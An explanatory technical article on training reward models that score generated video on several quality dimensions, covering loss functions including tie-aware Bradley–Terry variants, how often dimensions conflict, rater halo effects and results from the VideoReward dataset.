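# Training a reward model on several quality dimensions that can conflict

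## What a multi-dimensional reward model is

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model, such as a chatbot's answer or a clip from a video generator. Engineers build one when they cannot write a formula for quality but people can recognise it. People compare or rate thousands of outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their judgments. It can then score new outputs without human review. A multi-dimensional reward model gives several scores at once, one for each aspect of quality. For a generated video, these might be visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, which is how closely the video matches the written prompt.

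One output can be better than another on one dimension and worse on a different one. For example, suppose a model generates two videos from the prompt "a dog jumps over a red fence". Video A is sharp but shows a blue fence, while Video B is blurrier but shows a red one. The dog jumps equally well in both.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to judge pairs like this one for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, and their guidelines cover most of this case. Visual quality covers what an annotator can judge without considering movement, such as clarity and detail. Motion quality covers stability, natural movement and the amount of movement. Text alignment covers whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera work fit the prompt. So A wins on visual quality, B wins on text alignment, and they tie on motion quality. The fence's colour doesn't count against A on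 visual quality, because a blue fence is plausible. Blur is harder to assign to one dimension, because the guidelines also count clarity of motion under motion quality, so blur bad enough to hide the jump would count against B there too. Two outputs form a conflicting pair when each wins on at least one dimension.

### What the scores are for

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for language models: train a model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model's scores. Three methods are common for the last step, and video work uses close variants of all three.

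- In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring outputs more likely while a penalty keeps the generator close to where it started.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the generator trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse output, with no reward model inside the loss.
- In best-of-n sampling, the generator makes n outputs for one prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so nobody retrains anything.

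DPO still needs preference pairs, and in video a reward model often supplies them. Liu and colleagues used their reward model to relabel their own training videos before running DPO on them. *MIRA* (2026), a method for videos of hands handling objects, scores clips with several rewards and selects preference pairs by consensus among them. This kind of filter would probably discard the dog-and-fence pair.

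In each case, the quality of the scores limits how good the generator's output can be. Lambert points out that drawing more samples helps only if the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones. A wrong score does more harm in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the generator towards whatever raises the score. *Astrolabe* (2026), which presents a training method for fast video generators, argues that a single score hides the separate qualities and often leads the generator to exploit one at the expense of the others. It therefore uses a reward with separate visual, motion and text components.

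### Why video work moved to several scores

Before 2025, most evaluation of generated video relied on fixed metrics. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, FVD does the same with features of whole videos, and the CLIP score measures how similar an image and a text are in a shared feature space. *FIRM-Video* (2026) notes that FID and the CLIP score often agree poorly with human judgments. Each metric also covers only one aspect of quality. According to *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026), running a separate model for every aspect is expensive and leaves a fragmented pipeline. VideoScore (2024) produces five scores with one model, and VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2025, produces three.

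Researchers now largely agree that a reward model should give several scores. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of how developers adapt video generators after their initial training, write that a single scalar score cannot capture alignment in video. In the results they collect from VBench, a benchmark that grades generators on each dimension separately, three methods all score 98.4 for smooth motion but score 42.2, 52.8 and 68.1 for the amount of motion. The three methods do not all share the same base model and test set-up, so these differences are weak evidence of which method is best, but they show that a score for smoothness cannot replace one for the amount of motion.

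### Backbone and heads

Most of the reward models discussed here have two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained network, usually a language model, and for video one that also accepts images or frames. It turns the prompt and the output into a list of numbers called features, written *h*. In the standard design for text, Lambert explains, *h* is the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The head is a small final layer that turns those features into a score. With one head per dimension, the score for dimension *k* is

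$$s_k = w_k \cdot h,$$

where *w_k* is a list of weights as long as *h*. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A feature that tracks sharpness should get a large weight in the visual-quality head and a weight near zero in the text-alignment head.

To build such a model, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its next-word prediction layer with a linear layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the pretrained models in use range from roughly 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues use one with 8 billion parameters and a linear layer that outputs five scores.

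The heads are tiny compared with the backbone. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses a backbone of about a billion parameters that outputs 2,048 features. Three linear heads on those features would have 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights in total, so the three dimensions would share nearly all of the model's computation.

How much this matters depends on which parts of the model are trained. *OR Else* freezes its backbone and trains only the head, which is slightly deeper and has about a million parameters and a single output. If a developer froze the backbone of a video reward model and trained separate linear heads on separate labels, the dimensions could not affect each other. Liu and colleagues update the backbone, so a label about sharpness can change the features used to compute the text-alignment score.

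Some recent models have no heads of this kind. According to *RewardVerse* (2026), VideoScore2 is a generative evaluator that writes its assessment as text, with scores for visual quality, text alignment and physical common sense. The question of what a model learns from a label applies to these models too, but it is easier to follow in a model with heads, where each score has its own weights.

### Two basic losses

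A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Which one fits depends on whether annotators rated single outputs or compared two.

For ratings the usual choice is squared error. If annotators gave a video the rating *z_k* on dimension *k*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = (s_k - z_k)^2.$$

Suppose video A has a rating of 2 out of 5 for text alignment and video B has a 4. Training then moves the model's score for A towards 2 and its score for B towards 4, without comparing the two videos.

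For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss. It starts from an assumption about people, namely that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores, the margin:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made, so if they preferred A,

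$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

With equal scores, the model gives each side a 50% chance and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If A's score is 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.127, and if it is 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.127.

By the same formula, the strength of the push on the scores is 1 − σ(*m*), where *m* is the winner's margin: 0.5 for equal scores, 0.12 when the winner leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. The push keeps growing as the model's ranking gets more wrong, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is not quite right to describe it as largest for pairs with similar scores. This growth is useful when the label is correct, but when an annotator clicked the wrong button, the bad label pushes hardest on a model that had the pair right.

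Squared-error loss also ties the scores to the rating scale, while Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. This doesn't matter with one dimension, but with three, a 1.3 for visual quality isn't comparable to a 1.3 for text alignment. Liu and colleagues normalize each dimension's scores before averaging them into one.

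### How to tell whether a score is any good

Two measures come up again and again. Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same outputs, one by the model's score and one by human rating. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* outputs and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d_i* is the gap between output *i*'s two ranks. If a model ranks four videos correctly except that it swaps the top two, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

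Pairwise accuracy is the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher score. The four videos above make six pairs, and the model ranks five of them correctly, an accuracy of 83%. Random scoring would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Both measures are most informative when reported separately for each dimension. The baseline model in Wang and colleagues' experiments reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.81 for visual quality and 0.51 for text alignment. Its average over five dimensions is 0.68, which doesn't reflect its performance on either one.

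Ties complicate pairwise accuracy. Liu and colleagues report it both without and with tied pairs. When ties are included, a margin below a threshold counts as a predicted tie, and they choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. On their benchmark, random scores then reach 59% for motion quality, because about that share of the motion pairs are ties and a model can get all of those right by predicting a tie for every pair. Their own model scores 66%, only seven points above random scores. Without ties, it scores 75%, against a chance level of 50%.

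### Two ways to train on the same pair

Now suppose that the dog-and-fence pair is in the training set. There are two ways to use it.

Aggregated training reduces the pair to one label before computing any loss. The label can come from an annotator who says which video is better overall. An annotator who cares about picture quality picks A and one who cares about matching the request picks B, but the label doesn't record why. Alternatively, the developer can collect a judgment on each dimension and merge them. If a win for A counts as +1 and a win for B as −1, the pair's scores are +1, 0 and −1, which sum to zero, so two clear preferences become a tie.

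Per-dimension training keeps the labels apart, computes a loss for each and adds the losses. Leaving motion aside, since the plain Bradley–Terry loss has no place for a tie, the loss for this pair is

$$L = -\lambda_{v}\log\sigma\big(s_{v}(A)-s_{v}(B)\big)\;-\;\lambda_{t}\log\sigma\big(s_{t}(B)-s_{t}(A)\big),$$

where *v* stands for visual quality, *t* for text alignment, and each λ sets how much a dimension counts in training. The first term pushes A's visual score above B's, and the second pushes B's text score above A's.

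Both approaches are in use for language models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models each way. One version had a single output and a Bradley–Terry loss on overall preferences. The other had one output per attribute, such as correctness, coherence or verbosity, and a squared-error loss on ratings. After training, they merged the second version's attribute scores into one number by searching for the weights that best predicted human preferences. The separate scores are still available after this step, but they would not be if the labels had been merged before training.

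Per-dimension training is not clearly better than aggregated training, because each has an open problem. If the overall label for the pair is "A", aggregated training lowers the loss by raising A's total score relative to B's, whichever features the increase comes from. The model might learn to reward sharpness, which is correct, but it might also learn to reward fences of the wrong colour. Over many thousands of pairs, such errors could average out, or they could leave a score that mixes the dimensions in proportions nobody chose.

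Per-dimension training moves each head in the right direction for this pair, but it needs more labels. Both losses also change the same backbone, so an update that makes the features better at separating sharp from blurry video could make them better or worse at separating red from blue.

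## Choosing the dimensions and measuring how often they disagree

A developer has to choose the dimensions before anyone can label the dog-and-fence pair on each one. This choice limits which conflicts the labels can show. If a single dimension covered both sharpness and the colour of the fence, the labels could not show that these two qualities favour different videos.

### Four sets of dimensions

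Besides VideoReward's three dimensions, three sets from 2024 are worth comparing. They are mostly of historical interest now, but they divide quality up in very different ways.

*VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had raters score single videos on five dimensions: visual quality, temporal consistency (whether objects and people stay the same throughout), dynamic degree (how much changes), text alignment, and factual consistency (whether the content fits common sense and known facts). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had raters score chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

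In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided quality most finely, into nine dimensions for video, 20 sub-dimensions and 64 yes/no questions. They wrote a graded scale for each sub-dimension and split each scale into yes/no questions. The model answers these, and a dimension's score is the sum of the weights of its "yes" answers. They fitted the weights to overall human preferences on 1,795 pairs of videos.

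| Set | Output | Dimensions | What shares a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | Video | 5 | Clearness, brightness and colour are all visual quality |
| HelpSteer2 | Text | 5 | Helpfulness is close to an overall judgment |
| VisionReward | Video | 9, from 64 questions | Little in any one answer, but each dimension's score adds several answers up |
| VideoReward | Video | 3 | Clarity, plausibility, beauty and safety are all visual quality; stability and amount of movement are both motion quality |

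Dividing quality into fine-grained dimensions takes a lot of annotation. VisionReward's annotators gave about 2 million answers on 33,000 videos, or roughly 60 per video. But a developer who finds that a dimension mixes two things can regroup the existing answers. VideoReward's labels don't allow this, because an annotator who preferred one video's visual quality didn't record whether the reason was clarity or beauty.

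On some of these dimensions, also, neither a high nor a low score is better in itself. Verbosity is one example, and its correlation with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings is only 0.06. Dynamic degree is another, since a video of a sleeping dog should not move much. Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, asked Gemini, a Google model, to rate videos overall, and looked for the mix of six automatic metrics that best matched its ratings. That mix gave dynamic degree more weight for prompts describing fast action than for prompts describing slight movement.

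We can't count conflicts that involve dynamic degree until we decide, for each prompt, whether more movement is better. He et al. average all five scores to predict which of two videos people prefer, so they treat more movement as better for every prompt.

### How one dimension can hide a conflict

VideoReward's motion quality dimension shows the problem most clearly, because it rewards both stability and amount of movement. Suppose that in one video a dog makes a full jump but its legs flicker and merge, while in another it slowly lifts a paw without any flicker. The first video is better on amount of movement and the second on stability. The annotator can give only one motion label, so the data doesn't record the conflict.

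Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, argue that this kind of pair is common. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips easily but struggle with fast action, so annotators often prefer the slow clip. To see how such preferences affect a generator, the team trained one with ordinary DPO on about 10,000 video pairs with one overall label each, then measured smoothness and dynamic degree separately on 419 prompts describing human action. Smoothness rose from 93.6 to 97.4 and dynamic degree fell from 83.7 to 72.6, a gain and a loss that a single motion score would have blended. On a second set of 128 prompts, smoothness rose by 1.0 and dynamic degree fell by 3.9.

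The same paper has some evidence that the choice of pairs caused the loss. For a second version, Wu and colleagues made both videos in a pair by adding noise to the same real video and using the generator to remove it. The two results had nearly the same movement and differed in details, so annotators could not favour the stiller one. Dynamic degree fell only to 80.0, a drop about a third as large as the original one, while smoothness still reached 97.1. The new pairs were also less varied, so matching the movement was not the only change.

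Which video is better can also change during the clip. When annotators compared these five-second videos one second at a time, each video won at least one second in over 60% of the pairs. A label for the whole clip hides this conflict, because it records such a pair as a tie or as a win for the video with fewer visible faults.

### Where conflicts come from

Conflicts have at least three causes, and they call for different responses.

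One source of conflict is a trade-off in what generators can produce. Still videos look cleaner because movement gives a generator more chances to distort a limb. Real footage can be both sharp and lively, so this trade-off isn't inherent to video. Wu and colleagues found that their generator made clean, fast-moving clips more reliably when it started from a noisy copy of a real video. Liu and colleagues saw another trade-off, between motion quality and text alignment, when they steered a generator with different weights. These conflicts are worth keeping in the data because they will recur whenever the reward model scores that generator's output. They may become rarer as generators improve, so a conflict rate measured on 2024 videos could be out of date.

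The way the dimensions are defined can also make them disagree. Under VideoReward's instructions, a largely static video gets a low motion score, while text alignment includes whether the movement fits the prompt in type, scale and direction. For the prompt "a sleeping dog", a nearly still video should therefore win on text alignment and lose on motion quality. If the prompt specifies a jump and the dog stays put, the video loses on both, so one fault counts twice. Imaginative prompts can cause similar conflicts. One prompt in the test set that Oshima and colleagues used describes a giraffe in a lifeguard outfit watching over a crowded pool. A video that shows exactly this has perfect text alignment, but a strict rater could mark it down for factual consistency. Better generators won't remove these conflicts, but clearer guidelines might, such as an instruction to judge the amount of movement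 against the prompt.

The last cause is random mistakes by raters. Even if two dimensions measured exactly the same thing, they would seem to conflict whenever a rater misjudged one of them. Annotators for VisionReward agreed on about 89% of yes/no answers, so two identical questions would get different answers about 11% of the time if the mistakes were independent.

### Is there a halo effect?

Other rating habits hide conflicts. One is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one dimension tends to raise a rater's scores on the others. An annotator who likes how sharp video A is might be more forgiving about its blue fence. The labels for the two dimensions would then agree more often than the videos' quality justifies, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score sharp videos higher on text alignment.

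The published data contain hints of this but no clean test. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.18 with complexity. A high correlation with correctness is to be expected, because a wrong answer usually isn't helpful. Wang and colleagues point out that nearly all the HelpSteer2 answers were coherent, so good and bad answers differed mainly in correctness. In the older HelpSteer data, where coherence varied more, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85.

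However, 0.94 looks slightly too high once rater error is taken into account. The agreement between two HelpSteer2 raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for both attributes. If that figure is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

If raters' errors on helpfulness were unrelated to their errors on correctness, the correlation between the two averages could not be much above 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The observed correlation is higher, so raters who scored an answer's correctness too high probably tended to score its helpfulness too high as well. The difference is small, though, and the calculation is approximate. The shared errors could also arise without a halo effect, since a rater who misses a factual error has good reason to overrate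 both.

The VideoScore data are harder to interpret. VideoScore compared human ratings with a simple measure of how similar neighbouring frames are. As expected, this measure correlated positively with temporal consistency (0.31) and negatively with dynamic degree (−0.31). But it also correlated with visual quality (0.33) and factual consistency (0.30), though similarity between frames has little to do with common sense. Flicker may have made raters harsher overall, or weak generators may produce flicker, blur and nonsense together, in which case the raters were right. The team also gave real videos top marks on every dimension by rule. These make up 80 of the 760 test videos, which raises the correlations between dimensions without any rater being involved. The correlation with text alignment was only 0.05, so any halo effect did not reach every dimension.

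These figures also don't show how temporal consistency and dynamic degree relate to each other. If two ratings have correlations of 0.31 and −0.31 with a third measure, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −1 to about 0.8.

### Why unrelated dimensions still conflict

The most detailed published measurement of conflict comes from images. Pick-a-Pic v2 is a dataset of about a million pairs of generated images, each with a human choice. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, added scores from four models: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP for the match between image and text, HPSv2 for overall quality and PickScore for alignment with the prompt. They report these correlations:

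| | Human choice | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.26 | | | |
| Aesthetic | 0.01 | −0.05 | | |
| HPSv2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.11 | |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.43 |

Jang and colleagues take the aesthetic figures as direct evidence of conflict between rewards. This is true in one sense, but it's easy to misread. A correlation near zero means that the winner on one dimension says almost nothing about the winner on the other. Opposition would mean that the winner on one usually loses on the other, and that requires a strongly negative correlation. If the differences between two images follow a normal distribution, the chance that two dimensions with correlation *r* favour the same image is

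$$P(\text{same winner}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

By this calculation, the aesthetic score and PickScore rank the same image higher 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. HPSv2 and PickScore do so 66% of the time. The correlation would have to be −0.5 for the two dimensions to agree only a third of the time.

Even so, unrelated dimensions produce a lot of conflicting pairs. With *k* independent dimensions and no ties, output A wins on all of them with probability (1/2)^*k*, and so does B. The share of pairs that agree on every dimension is therefore

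$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which is 25% for three dimensions and 6.25% for five. Nothing has to trade off against anything else for most pairs to conflict.

Jang and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs without conflict, which discarded 82% of the data. Five independent dimensions without ties would have lost about 94%, so the 18% that survived is nearly three times what independence predicts. This is probably partly because PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP tend to agree. The team also sorted each model's scores into 100 bins and counted two images in the same bin as tied, which reduces the number of possible conflicts. The discarded pairs still matter for training, and ordinary DPO did worse when trained only on conflicting pairs than on a random sample.

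Ties can change the conflict rate a great deal. If each dimension is tied in a share *t* of pairs, independently of the others, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$1 - 2\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^k + t^k.$$

Three independent dimensions would conflict on 75% of pairs if there were no ties, and on 28% if half the comparisons on each dimension were ties. Most motion comparisons in VideoReward's benchmark are ties, so a conflict rate from that data would not be comparable with one from a dataset whose annotators had to pick a winner. When Xu and colleagues choose pairs for DPO, they allow ties but require one video to score at least as high as the other on every dimension. With nine independent dimensions, this rule would keep 0.4% of pairs if there were no ties and 15% if half the comparisons on each dimension were ties.

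### Scores from models are weaker evidence

Models score four of the five Pick-a-Pic dimensions, and the fifth is an overall human choice. So the 82% doesn't measure how often people would find one image more beautiful and the other closer to the prompt. The correlation of 0.01 between the aesthetic score and the human choice could mean that beauty hardly affected people's choices, or that the aesthetic predictor poorly predicts what those people found beautiful. People would need to rate each dimension to distinguish these explanations.

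The same caution applies to video. Oshima and colleagues compared six automatic metrics and found that dynamic degree tends to correlate negatively with many of the others. They conclude that optimizing one metric alone can reduce movement or damage consistency and aesthetic quality. That is a sensible warning for anyone using these metrics as rewards, but part of the conflict comes from how the metrics work. Subject consistency compares each frame with the first frame and the previous one. Motion smoothness removes every other frame, uses a model to reconstruct the missing frames from their neighbours, and measures the error. A frozen video gets the lowest possible dynamic degree but a perfect consistency score, and its smoothness score is near-perfect as long as the model can copy a still image. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if generators were equally good at still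 and moving scenes.

### Measuring conflict before training

A developer can measure how often the dimensions conflict on a small sample before paying for the full set of labels. None of the papers above describes the whole procedure, but it needs only standard statistics.

1. Collect a few hundred pairs, with both outputs in a pair made from the same prompt. Have people label every dimension, allow ties, and give some of the pairs to a second rater. With 400 pairs, a conflict rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.
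2. Compute a correlation matrix from the differences within pairs. Raw scores can mislead, because a hard prompt lowers both outputs on every dimension and makes the dimensions look more alike than they are.
3. Count the conflicting pairs, both for every two dimensions and for the whole set, and report the share of ties next to the result. Compare the count with what independent dimensions would give, and with how often two raters contradict each other on a single dimension. If two dimensions conflict no more often than two raters do on one dimension, the conflicts may be nothing but noise.
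4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 using only pairs in which both outputs come from the same generator.
5. Check for a halo. Take one rater's visual-quality labels and compute their correlation with the same rater's text-alignment labels, then with a second rater's text-alignment labels for the same pairs. If the first correlation is clearly higher, raters are carrying impressions from one dimension to the other, or they share a misunderstanding of the guidelines within their own work.

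Step 4 matters because differences between generators can hide a trade-off. Suppose an old generator makes two videos that score (2, 4) and (4, 2) for visual quality and text alignment, and a newer one makes two that score (6, 8) and (8, 6). Within each generator the correlation is −1, because the video that scores 2 points higher on one dimension scores 2 points lower on the other. Across all four videos the correlation is +0.6, because the newer generator is better on both dimensions.

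Video datasets may have this problem. He and colleagues chose 11 generators so that quality would range from low to high. Liu and colleagues used 12 generators released between June 2023 and September 2024, and each pair in their training data compares videos from two different generators. In many of those pairs, the newer generator's video could be better on every dimension. But when developers use the reward model to train a generator, it usually has to compare several outputs from that one generator for the same prompt. The conflict rate among those outputs is what matters then, and it may be much higher than the rate in the reward model's training data.

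## Collecting labels for each dimension and choosing the loss

Once a developer has chosen the dimensions, people have to judge outputs on each one. They can rate one output at a time, compare two, or answer yes/no questions. The format determines which losses the developer can use.

### Ratings, comparisons and yes/no questions

| Format | Cost | What it loses | Losses it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
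| Rating, such as 1 to 5 | One judgment per output and dimension | Differences smaller than one step of the scale | Squared error, or Bradley–Terry if the developer turns unequal ratings into wins |
| Comparison | One judgment per pair and dimension, with two outputs to look at | Whether both outputs are good or both are bad | Bradley–Terry, or a version of it with ties |
| Yes/no question | One quick answer per output, but often many questions | How far the output is from the line between yes and no | Cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer), or Bradley–Terry if the developer pairs a "yes" with a "no" |

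Rating every output takes fewer labels than comparing every pair when a prompt has many outputs. Ten videos need ten ratings per dimension but form 45 pairs, so developers who use comparisons usually label only some of the pairs.

The main weakness of ratings is that they hide small differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two chatbot answers on a five-point scale and then choose the better one, with no option to call a tie. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into wins can't recover these preferences, and in the team's early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings did comparatively badly.

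Comparisons capture small differences, but annotators may find them harder to agree on. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label the same videos both by passing or failing each one and by comparing pairs. They agreed 77% of the time on pass/fail and 55% of the time on comparisons. Much of this gap comes from chance, since people who guess would agree more often on pass/fail, which has fewer options. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons, so a smaller gap remains. The dimensions were fairly objective, such as deformed bodies and broken physics, and pass/fail might not do as well for a more subjective one like beauty.

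Pass/fail labels can train a model that ranks videos. Lian and colleagues count every passing video as better than every failing one, even if the prompts differ, and apply a pairwise loss. Pairing across prompts and pairing within them both gave about 77% accuracy on deformity and physics, but pairing across prompts can also use videos that are the only one for their prompt. A model trained with cross-entropy alone reached 76.0%, against 78.5% for the pairwise loss, and its average margin between passing and failing videos was less than half as large.

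### When a dimension has no label

Datasets rarely cover the same dimensions. One might have labels for visual quality and motion quality but none for text alignment. The standard solution is to mask the missing term, which means leaving it out of the loss:

$$L = \frac{\sum_k m_k L_k}{\sum_k m_k},$$

where *L_k* is the loss on dimension *k*, and *m_k* is 1 if the example has a label for that dimension and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a mask of this kind to train one model on 569,000 examples of text with 19 attributes between them, although each example has labels for only some of the attributes. If they had filled the gaps with zeros or average ratings, they would have trained the model to predict made-up answers.

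Because of the denominator, each label in an example with three labels gets a weight of 1/3, while the label in a single-label example gets a weight of 1. A dimension whose labels come mostly from single-label datasets will therefore count for more in training. A developer who doesn't want this can drop the denominator and set each dimension's weight directly.

If annotators judged the two jumps in the dog-and-fence pair equally good, their tie is information about motion, and masking the tie like a missing label would discard it.

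### The VideoReward dataset

Liu and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for VideoReward, which lets researchers compare losses on the same videos. They took prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, expanded them with GPT-4o, and removed repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe ones. Twelve generators produced 108,000 videos from the remaining 16,000 prompts, and the team combined these videos into 182,000 pairs, with each video appearing in 3.4 pairs on average. The six newest generators made 82% of the videos in these pairs, counting repeats, so the labels mostly reflect the faults of 2024 models.

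Annotators compared each pair on three dimensions, choosing "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" for each. The same annotators also rated every video from 1 to 5 on each dimension. Three people judged each sample independently, and a reviewer decided the final label if they disagreed. For 182,000 pairs, this comes to about 1.6 million comparisons, not counting the ratings.

The reviewer makes the labels more consistent, but the final label no longer shows whether the annotators were unanimous or split. The ratings may also be better than usual, because someone comparing two videos can adjust their ratings to match the comparison, which a person rating a single video can't do.

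For testing, the team built a separate benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench, with 26,500 pairs from 420 prompts. Its annotators compared videos on the same three dimensions and overall, but gave no ratings.

### Why ties matter more with several dimensions

Two videos can differ clearly overall and still be equally good on one dimension. On VideoGen-RewardBench, roughly 17% of overall comparisons are ties, compared with about 26% for text alignment, 47% for visual quality and 59% for motion quality. If ties on the three dimensions were independent, 84% of pairs would be tied on at least one dimension.

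Liu and colleagues don't list the shares of ties, but we can estimate them from the accuracy they report for random scores. For visual and motion quality, that accuracy equals the share of ties. When ties are rarer, random scores are most accurate if no pair is called a tie, and their accuracy is then (1 − *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties. Their accuracy of 42% on overall quality could therefore mean that either 42% or about 17% of pairs are ties. The share can't be 42%, because one tested model scored only 39%, and it would have scored 42% by calling every pair a tie. The same reasoning applies to text alignment.

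The plain Bradley–Terry loss has no term for ties, so the motion head gets no training signal from the dog-and-fence pair and may give the sharper video a higher motion score. This error can change the overall result. Suppose A leads by 1.0 on visual quality and trails by 1.2 on text alignment. B should win the sum by 0.2, but if the motion head wrongly puts A ahead by 0.5, A wins by 0.3. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of error in practice when their Bradley–Terry model gave large margins to many pairs that annotators had called ties.

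### A loss that includes ties

For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues used a model of ties that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, it assumes that judges can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. The probabilities are

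$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + \theta e^{s_B}},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, e^{s_A} e^{s_B}}{(e^{s_A} + \theta e^{s_B})(e^{s_B} + \theta e^{s_A})},$$

where *θ* is at least 1 and a larger *θ* makes ties more likely. The formula for B winning is the first one with A and B swapped, and the three probabilities add up to one. With *θ* = 1, ties have probability zero and the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For larger values, the chance that A wins is σ(*m* − log *θ*), where *m* is A's margin, so A needs a lead of log *θ* to have a 50% chance of winning.

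Liu and colleagues set *θ* to 5, which gives these probabilities:

| A's margin | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When two responses have equal scores, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are exactly 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A win becomes more likely than a tie when the score margin reaches about 1.5.

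The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotators' label. When the label is a tie, training pushes the two scores together with a strength equal to the difference between the two win probabilities, which is zero for equal scores and 0.57 at a margin of 2. When the label is a win for A, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − P(A wins). At a margin of 2, this strength is 0.40, compared with 0.12 for the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so the tie model keeps widening the margin on clear wins for longer.

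When two outputs have equal scores, the probability of a tie is (*θ* − 1)/(*θ* + 1). Chen and colleagues chose *θ* = 3, which makes this probability one half. Liu and colleagues used the same value for all three dimensions, although ties are more than twice as common for motion quality as for text alignment. A separate *θ* for each dimension seems worth trying. *θ* can also be learned during training. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) writes *θ* as 1 + *e*^α, which keeps *θ* above 1, and fits α together with the other parameters.

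In a well-known alternative by Davidson (1970), the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from who it is, while in Rao and Kupper's model the threshold affects both. In practice the two behave similarly. Chen and colleagues tried both in DPO for language models, and with either one they could add ties to the data without the performance loss that ties caused in ordinary DPO.

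### What changing the loss does

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their reward model with different losses and tested them on VideoGen-RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ties and then without.

| Loss | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | 54.23 / 73.61 | 61.16 / 65.56 | 52.60 / 70.95 | 58.39 / 70.16 |
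| Bradley–Terry | 52.33 / 77.10 | 59.43 / 73.50 | 53.06 / 71.62 | 61.22 / 72.58 |
| Bradley–Terry with ties | 60.52 / 76.31 | 64.64 / 72.40 | 53.55 / 72.12 | 61.50 / 73.39 |

Moving from ratings to comparisons helps most on motion quality, where accuracy without ties rises from 65.56 to 73.50. Visual quality gains 3.5 points and text alignment gains less than one point. Motion quality probably gains the most because many videos have the same motion rating even though annotators can see a difference when they compare them.

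However, the Bradley–Terry model is less accurate than the ratings model on visual and motion quality when ties are included. Its accuracy on motion quality is 59.43%, hardly better than the 59% from calling every pair a tie, so its margins are almost useless for telling ties from wins.

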